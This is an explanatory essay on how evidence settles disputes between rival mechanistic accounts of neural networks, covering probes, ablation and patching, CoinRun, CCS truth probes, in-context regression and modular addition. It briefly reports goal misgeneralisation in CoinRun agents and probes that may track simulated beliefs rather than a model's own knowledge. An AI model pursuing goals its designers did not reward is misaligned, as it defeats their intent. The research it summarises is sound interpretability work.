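# Which kinds of evidence have settled disputes over how neural networks work

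## What is a rival mechanistic account, and when is the rivalry settled?

A mechanistic account of a neural network explains a behaviour by identifying the parts of the trained network that produce it and describing what each part does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that seeks such accounts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places the field in a longer tradition, since biologists and neuroscientists also explain a phenomenon by showing how organised parts and activities produce it. Researchers have several times given different accounts of the same network, or the same kind of network, that each fitted the evidence available at the time. Such accounts are rivals when they explain the same behaviour and cannot all be true as stated. In one well-known case, researchers proposed two different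 algorithms, nicknamed the clock and the pizza, to explain networks trained on modular addition.

### What a network contains and how researchers examine it

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers in steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The results of each layer are called activations, and they change with the input. If x is the input and f₁, f₂ and so on are the operations of the layers, then a₀ = x, a₁ = f₁(a₀), a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on. The last layer's activations are the output, which in a language model gives a score to every possible next word or piece of a word. For example, an artificial neuron might have two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a rule that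 outputs 1 only when the sum exceeds 1.5. It then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

A researcher who has the network on her own machine can print all of these numbers. But they are unlabeled, and a modern language model has billions of them, so she needs tools to interpret them.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a logistic regression that uses layer 12 activations to classify text as positive or negative, with 92% accuracy on new cases. That result would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Linear probes recover parts of speech from the language model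 BERT with over 97% accuracy, yet when Elazar and colleagues (2021, cited by Joshi and colleagues) removed the information that such probes use, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed.

The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons form a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow in that space along which some quantity supposedly varies, and a linear probe gives one such direction. Researchers can also add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. In some language models, the right addition makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer.

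A circuit is a subset of the network's components that is thought to carry out a particular computation. A standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another.

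Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they remove a component or replace its output with an uninformative value. For example, they might set one attention head's output to zero and see whether "Mary" loses probability. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. They might run the model on the sentence in which John gives the drink, run it again with the two names swapped, and copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the model now answers "John", that head carried information about who was to receive the drink. The details of the procedure can matter a good deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

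Joshi and colleagues rank evidence of this kind on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Probes show association. Ablation and patching show what happens, on average and on the prompts tested, when somebody changes a component. Neither method establishes the counterfactual claim that one particular answer would have been different without the component, or shows that no other part of the network could have done the same job. In a pilot survey of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims were worded more strongly than their methods could support, typically by saying "the circuit" where patching had established only *a* circuit. The figure is rough because language models did most of the labelling, and it drops to 47.0% if merely conventional phrases are not counted as overstatements. Two papers that each claim to have found "the circuit" look like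 rivals, even though the evidence in each may support only the weaker claim to have found a circuit, and both weaker claims can be true.

### How two accounts can fit the same evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains about the smallest possible example of rival accounts. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose one researcher holds that the signal travels through A. She ablates B to 0, and the output still equals the input every time. A colleague who favours B can ablate A and get equally good evidence. Preferring the smaller circuit does not break the tie, because each circuit has one node, but forcing a single node to 1 while X is 0 does. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which contradicts the account that the signal travels through B alone. Forcing B to 1 contradicts the other account in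 the same way, so the system has both routes.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks. They used small networks that compute Boolean functions (combinations of "and", "or" and "not") so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

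Méloux and colleagues tried both of the strategies that interpretability researchers use, and neither gave a unique explanation of this network. The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits did. An interpretation assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit so that the neuron's activations matched the gate's values, and circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. To test an algorithm, they replaced a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another, made the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and checked whether the outputs agreed. They tried two algorithms and both passed perfectly, with 159 minimal ways of assigning an algorithm's steps to groups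 of neurons.

Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone held 3,209 valid circuits, though this count applies to the whole network only if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit.

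Some of these explanations differ less than their number suggests. In a second XOR network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas fitted. One builds XOR from "A or B" and "not both". Another builds it from "both" and "neither" and negates the result. Méloux and colleagues list the steps of these two formulas on the same neurons, so the formulas differ only in whether a high activation stands for a statement or its denial. Few people would call that a dispute about how the network works. Other entries in the list place a step on a different neuron, which is a more substantive disagreement.

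Méloux and colleagues also suggest, in reply to their own result, that an explanation may only need to predict what the network does and let people control it. In that case, several explanations can be good at once, and nobody has to ask which is closest to the truth. This seems right if the rivals agree wherever anyone relies on them, but nobody tests every case. Joshi and colleagues, answering a similar pragmatic view, object that success on a set of test cases supports a wider conclusion only when it rules out the accounts that would pass the same tests and fail later.

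Toy networks might be a special case, and several papers have examined the same question in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters, and concludes that they implement identical functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analysis choices that a competent researcher could defend and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. This difference matters more than the number of circuits found, because circuits are real rivals if they compute different functions but may be the same mechanism if they compute the same one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* adds that alternative circuits are common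 when a model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident.

Networks that perform the same task perfectly can also use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

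### What makes evidence discriminating

An observation helps decide between two accounts to the extent that one makes it more probable than the other does. The likelihood ratio, P(evidence | account A) / P(evidence | account B), measures this. By Bayes' rule, a researcher multiplies her earlier odds on A against B by this ratio to get her new odds.

Suppose a researcher starts at even odds between accounts A and B and runs a test that the network passes with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.8 if B is true. If the network passes, the odds move only to 1.125 to 1, even though the result was 90% likely if A is true. Passing a test with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 would have moved them to 18 to 1. She would need 25 passes on the first test to reach the same odds, and the passes would have to be independent, which repeated tests on one network with one tool seldom are. In the limiting case,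 the 85 perfect XOR circuits all reproduce the network's answers with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is exactly 1, and more data of the same kind would not change the odds.

The ratio compares only A with B, so both could be wrong even at odds of 18 to 1. Researchers also have to derive the probabilities from the accounts, preferably before the test. If an account is vague enough to fit any result, no result can refute it or support it much.

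Four kinds of evidence could plausibly yield high ratios: off-distribution inputs, weight-level analysis, training evidence and new interventions. We can easily imagine testing each on a task from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026). A network receives ten numbers from 1 to 10 and reports whether every number occurs exactly once. It might sort the list and compare it with the sequence from 1 to 10, or it might look for a repeated number, because a list of ten with no repeats must contain every number in the range. Both procedures give the right answer on every list in the task.

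An off-distribution input is unlike the inputs used to train the network or first test the account. If the 4 in a correct list is replaced with an 11, sorting gives the answer "no" while the search for repeats gives "yes". Williams and colleagues argue, against the view that behaviour tells us nothing about mechanism, that odd answers in edge cases and patterns of breakdown can be signatures of particular algorithms. But training never shaped how the network handles 11, so its answer may reflect neither procedure.

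Weight-level analysis works out what a network computes from its parameters, while other methods rely on its activity on sampled inputs. For example, if the weights that compare two positions respond to whether the numbers are equal but never to which is larger, the network cannot sort.

Training evidence comes from observing a network as it trains, or from retraining it with one factor changed. For example, saved copies of the weights might show that the network solved the task long before its activations contained any information about the numbers' order. That would be hard to explain if the network solves the task by sorting.

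A new intervention changes activations or weights in a way that earlier experiments did not. For example, an experimenter might find the activations that hold each number's rank in the list and overwrite one rank with another. The answer should change if the sorting account is right and stay the same if the other account is.

### How a dispute can end

An account is refuted when it fails and its rival survives, as the sorting account would if the weights could register only equality. Two accounts merge when both prove to be parts of a fuller one, as with the two nodes that copy X, where "through A" and "through B" each describe half of the mechanism. A dispute is divided when each account holds for different models or inputs. On the sentences about John and Mary, as Sun and Toneva recount, Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2, while Tigges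 and colleagues found a different one that recurs across the sizes of Pythia. Two people who disagree about how "language models" do the task could therefore both be right about the models they examined. A dispute is open when the evidence has not yet decided it.

Disputes can stay open because evidence is missing or because there is no single fact to find. To illustrate missing evidence, Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. A magnet would distinguish them, so a test with an extreme likelihood ratio exists, but nobody has run it. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition regardless of what the researcher wants to explain. In neuroscience, the firing of a neuron is a simple step at one level and a whole mechanism of ion channels at the level below, and neither description is more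 real than the other. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions, so every possible test between them has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### When two accounts describe the same algorithm

Telling a real rivalry from a difference of notation requires a criterion for when two algorithms are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR formulas with reversed labels count as one interpretation by that standard, provided the analyst may swap the labels 0 and 1.

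Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They take two networks and produce variants of each by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. They measure how closely two networks resemble each other by how well a linear transformation can convert one's activations into the other's. The score is 1 if each network's variants resemble their parent no more often than they resemble the other network, and 0 if they always resemble their parent more closely.

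For the list-checking task, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects whether two algorithms are of the same kind. On the sentences about John and Mary, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The list-checking result is stronger because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. For the language models, the procedure relied on earlier circuit studies to decide which components were irrelevant, so any mistakes in those studies carry over. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

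The criterion works only at a fixed level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that if the analyst may choose any level, all networks with the same outputs count as running the same algorithm, because any network can be described as a single box between input and output. The criterion also fails if there is no limit on how flexibly an algorithm's steps can be mapped to activations, because such a map can fit any algorithm.

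## What have inputs outside the usual distribution settled?

Researchers have used inputs outside the usual distribution to test claims about an agent's goal, a model's beliefs, a learning algorithm and a lookup mechanism. Some accounts failed these tests, and others merged. In one dispute, the most unusual inputs were evidence against both sides.

### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which sat at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably, but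 they could have learned either to go to the coin or just to go right.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

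Counting coins alone would have been a poor test of whether an agent was pursuing them, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into many on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a policy that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than that policy did, so the coin may have had some small influence on them.

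Moving the coin gave evidence against the idea that the agent had learned to "go to the coin", but it did not show whether the agent had learned to "go right" or "go to the wall at the end". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. Training also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. "Go to the wall" therefore roughly describes what the critic learned, but not what the component that chooses the moves learned.

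Several other goals would still fit the agent's behaviour. The agent always starts on the left, so "go right" and "get away from the start" produce the same behaviour unless somebody builds levels that start elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar position. Such an agent could be looking for coins where they have always been, and it might also walk through the wall.

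It is also unclear whether the agent has a goal or only a habit of pressing one button. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable the agent's path is if it pursues some goal with how probable it is if it follows some goalless rule. In a tiny grid world, a policy that went to the old location of its target had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it cannot settle whether the CoinRun agent has a goal.

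Experiments that changed the training levels support the view that the original levels had left the goal undetermined. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent learned to find coins everywhere when the training coins were placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level.

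The same approach works when goals differ in appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape.

### Probes for truth

A probe for truth normally needs labelled examples. But the labels record what people believe, and a model could know something its trainers do not. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find a model's knowledge without labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that CCS finds something other than the model's knowledge.

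CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations of one layer. She rescales the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, so that the probe has less opportunity to detect the last word. Then she trains a probe that outputs a probability p₊ for the first text and p₋ for the second, and that makes the following sum as small as possible over all the questions:

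(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than knowledge would satisfy these conditions, and on ordinary prompts the probes gave accurate answers. The rival account is that CCS finds whichever yes-or-no feature is most prominent in the activations, which on ordinary prompts happens to be the right answer.

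Farquhar and colleagues first prove that a probe can satisfy the conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, not just knowledge. Let h be 1 if the question has the property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0. The second is the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0. A probe that only detects mentions of animals therefore gets a perfect score. However, the proof shows only that such a probe exists, and training might never find it.

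The experiments show that training does find such probes. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Neither word is relevant to the review, so a probe that reads the model's knowledge should have been unaffected. But accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, a substantial number with 100% accuracy.

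Next they replaced the random words with an opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised probes now predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. With a model further trained to follow instructions, the text had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the result was as clear.

In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic, and she was always right except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

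A supervised probe, which learns from the correct answers, worked well throughout, so the added words had not erased the information about the review, and the unsupervised methods had picked up something more prominent. The consistency conditions seem to contribute little even on ordinary prompts, because CCS and a method that ignores those conditions agreed more often than their separate accuracies would predict.

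These results refute the claim that consistency is enough to identify knowledge, but it is less clear what the probes tracked instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment might only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice, rather than represent Alice's opinion. Stating her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it", could help to distinguish these possibilities.

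Levinstein and Herrmann (2023, cited by Farquhar and colleagues) also found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Negated sentences are a natural test for any probe of this kind, because adding "not" usually reverses a sentence's truth but barely changes its topic or wording. The probe's answer should therefore change if it tracks truth but not if it tracks topic.

### Gradient descent or a second-order method

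Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can learn from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they often study it with linear regression because they know the right answer. A prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each x is a list of numbers and each y is a weighted sum of them, y = w·x, with a different w in every prompt. The network then gets a new x and has to predict its y.

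von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that the network runs gradient descent inside itself. Gradient descent starts with a guess for w, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it in whichever direction reduces the squared error fastest. If X is the table of example inputs with one example per row, y is the column of their answers, and S = XᵀX, the update is

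wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − Xᵀy)

where η is the step size. Starting from zero, one step gives w₁ = ηXᵀy, so the prediction for a new input x is η times the sum of all the yᵢ(xᵢ·x). This is close to what an attention layer does anyway, since it adds up information from earlier items and weights each one by a product between items. The match is exact for "linear" attention, which omits the step that normally turns those products into proportions.

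The evidence that a single linear attention layer performs gradient descent is very good. von Oswald and colleagues found that training produced the weights they had worked out by hand, apart from a rescaling. They also tested the layer on inputs larger than those in training. Gradient descent does badly on these inputs because its step size is wrong, and the trained layer did equally badly. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but they closely matched GD++, a variant that transforms the inputs to correct for the curvature of the error.

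Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention and reached a different conclusion. They argue that it behaves much more like the iterative Newton method, which builds up an approximation M to the inverse of S:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = MₖXᵀy

This is a second-order method, which means that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

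The two methods differ on ill-conditioned data, where the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number κ measures this as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, each gradient step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. The step size must be small enough that the guess doesn't overshoot in the steepest direction. With η = 1/λmax, each step multiplies the error in the flattest direction by 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 100, this factor is 0.99, and reducing the error to a thousandth takes 688 steps.

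Newton's method avoids this slow progress. If m is the current approximation to 1/λ, its relative error is 1 − mλ, and after one more iteration the error is

1 − (2m − m²λ)λ = (1 − mλ)²

Each iteration squares the error, so even if it starts at 0.9999, it falls below a thousandth after 17 iterations.

Fu and colleagues ran this test with a condition number of 100. They chose the directions at random for each prompt so that the network could not learn one fixed correction. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer performed as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on well-conditioned data. To match this with plain gradient descent, each of its 12 layers would have to do the equivalent of more than 160 steps.

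The network's intermediate predictions supported the same conclusion. On well-conditioned data, each layer from about the third to the ninth made as much progress as roughly three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially.

These inputs were probably unusual only for the gradient-descent account, because Fu and colleagues say they drew training and test prompts from the same distribution. The result is easier to interpret because training had shaped how the network handles such data.

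Plain gradient descent therefore fails to explain this network, but the evidence does not single out Newton's method. Another second-order method, BFGS, fits the layers similarly, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer, plus eight layers of overhead. The trained network seems to perform three per layer, so it presumably works differently from the construction in the proof. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, show that even linear attention can use two layers to perform a Newton step for inverting a matrix. Similar proofs exist for gradient descent, so they do little to show which method training produces.

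The ill-conditioned data may not rule out GD++. That variant multiplies the inputs by I − γS, where I is the identity matrix and γ is an adjustable number, which turns an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². In an idealised case where the eigenvalues are exactly 100 and 1, setting γ to 0.009 turns them into 1 and 0.98, so a single correction removes almost all of the ill-conditioning. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's method, and count this as support for their claim. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the algorithm.

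Results on more unusual inputs are a problem for both accounts. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that transformers trained on one fixed distribution of inputs can fail where ordinary least squares, the exact solution that Newton's method approaches, does well. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered examples in the prompt to force a particular wrong answer. This is easy to do to one step of gradient descent. Its prediction is a sum of the yᵢ(xᵢ·x), so changing a single yᵢ can produce almost any output.

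If a GPT-2-style transformer used the same algorithm, the same altered prompts should have fooled it, but they did not. Attacks also transferred poorly between these transformers and least squares, and even between larger transformers that differed only in their random training seed. Anwar and colleagues suggest that such networks may have learned different algorithms. This suggestion seems less secure than their result about gradient descent, because an attack designed for one network might exploit small errors that another network with the same algorithm does not share.

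The best answer to the dispute depends on the network. Gradient descent is the correct description of a single linear layer, but it is wrong, at least in its plain form, for deeper transformers with ordinary attention. What the deeper networks do on unfamiliar data is still an open question. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) still uses the older description, summarising a group of earlier studies as finding "basically the gradient descent algorithm".

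### Looking up one item in a long list

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer the question "Who loves pie?" The prevailing explanation was that the model uses position, first working out that "pie" is in the second pair and then retrieving the person from that pair. Much of the supporting evidence came from prompts with only two or three pairs, and studies that used seven pairs found weaker support.

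*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of 20 groups and considered two further mechanisms. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer word. All three mechanisms answer ordinary questions correctly, however long the list is, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had to use activation patching to tell them apart.

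In a short example of their method, the first prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenters copy the activations at the last word of the second prompt into the run on the first. If those activations contain Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", which is in the second pair of the first prompt. If they contain the name Ann, it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first prompt. If they contain a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If the copied activations make no difference, it should still answer "tea".

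In long lists, position almost entirely determined the model's answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for the rest. Many of the answers that didn't match the position still came from nearby groups. This helps explain why the positional account had looked so good, since in a list of two pairs every pair is either first or last.

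An answer of "pie" might mean only that the model had already found its answer before the experimenters copied the activations. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used another unusual input. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the copied activations held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first prompt. When they copied activations from one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

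They then built a simple model of how the three mechanisms combine. It gives the indicated position a bell-shaped score that spreads over neighbouring groups, and adds a score concentrated on one group for each of the other two mechanisms. The simple model's predictions for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, scored 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all the groups as equally likely.

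That comparison is a little unfair to the positional account, because it assumes that position always picks out exactly one group. With the bell-shaped spread, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Much of the old account's failure therefore came from treating position as exact, though adding the other two mechanisms still improved the fit considerably.

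The result is a combined account in which position is one of the three mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across all ten tasks in the two models they tested on every task. The balance between the mechanisms changed when they put up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler between the groups. The lexical mechanism weakened, and position became almost useless for groups in the first half of the list, except the first group.

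### Missing inputs and false rivals

An unusual input can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues tested the wall because they suspected it mattered, and they acknowledge that other goals might explain the same behaviour.

The problem is worse for probes of a model's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect that capable models can simulate what many people believe, and that each set of beliefs will be about as consistent as the model's own. Burns has suggested that there may be few features this consistent, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. If they are right, a probe might pass every existing test and still be detecting the beliefs of a simulated person whom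 researchers hadn't considered.

Varying the inputs can also make one mechanism look like several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other material, and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, with an ordinary mix as a control. The 75 circuits they extracted from five Pythia models differed between bands, and those for rare words were systematically larger. Two researchers could easily have published rival accounts if one had studied only common words and the other only rare ones.

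The differences largely disappeared when the authors tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections in the circuit for one band also helped on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. Circuits also differed between repeated extractions from the same band, which suggests that the search procedure was returning one of several interchangeable sets of connections.

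A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check that theirs could, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their procedure detected the difference, but it could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models or differences inside a single component.

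The opposite mistake is also possible. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that pooling examples can blend several real mechanisms into one circuit, and it looks for groups of examples that need separate circuits. In one case from Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, but the circuit for two-operand problems failed on three-operand ones. Someone who had tested only the first circuit on the easier problems would have concluded that the two circuits were interchangeable.

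## Do networks that learn modular addition use one algorithm or two?

Off-distribution inputs do little to show how a network performs modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. If the modulus is 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, and a well-trained network gets all of them right. Researchers who disagree about how it does this have to look inside the network. The first algorithm described was the clock, and researchers then found networks that seemed to use another, the pizza. More recently, other researchers have argued that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

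### Adding angles

Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of values that the network learns in training. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an algorithm for modular addition in a small transformer whose embeddings arranged the numbers around circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and described it as follows.

The number a becomes an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the frequency. The embedding holds the point at that angle, (cos wa, sin wa). To add two angles, the network has to multiply their coordinates:

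cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

An attention layer can supply these products, because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on another. The network then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock face, where p is 12 and k is 1, the numbers are 30 degrees apart. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees, which add up to 390. That is the same direction as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

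Trained networks usually have several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores from each. Tan, Gai and Zhang propose an explanation for why training produces circles in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026). In their theory, the weights that score the answers settle first, evenly spaced around a circle in one plane. The corrections that reach the embeddings during training then lie in that plane, and the embeddings end up on a matching circle.

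### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with constant attention, which gives the two numbers equal weight whatever they are. Such a layer can add embeddings but cannot multiply them, so the network should not be able to use the clock algorithm, yet it still learned modular addition.

Their explanation is that it averages the two points and works out the direction of the midpoint. The midpoint is

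cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket is a point at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the region around each line forms two opposite slices, as in a pizza. The network still has to double the angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can build absolute values. The score for each answer is then

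|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For the clock, the factor is always 1. The factor is the same for every c, so the right answer still scores highest unless the factor is 0, though sometimes by very little. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the difference is 7, half of 7 × 30 degrees is 105 degrees, and the factor is about 0.26. For 1 + 7, the angle is 90 degrees and the factor is 0. The points for 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers.

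No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but the factor can still fall to 0.027. Using several circles reduces the problem. The three main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. If two numbers differ by 10, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17.

### Tests that separated the two

Zhong and colleagues compared this network with one that had ordinary attention, and they derived the expected results from the formulas. They first tested how a small change to the embedding of a or b affects the score of an answer. In the pizza, the score depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing one number's embedding depends on the other number. Gradient symmetry, the average cosine similarity between the two effects, was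 99.37% for the constant-attention network and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

That second figure is low, but an ideal clock would score lower. In the clock formula, the two effects point in directions that differ by the angle w(a − b), so their similarity is the cosine of that angle, which averages zero over all pairs. The supposed clock network therefore already deviated somewhat from the formula.

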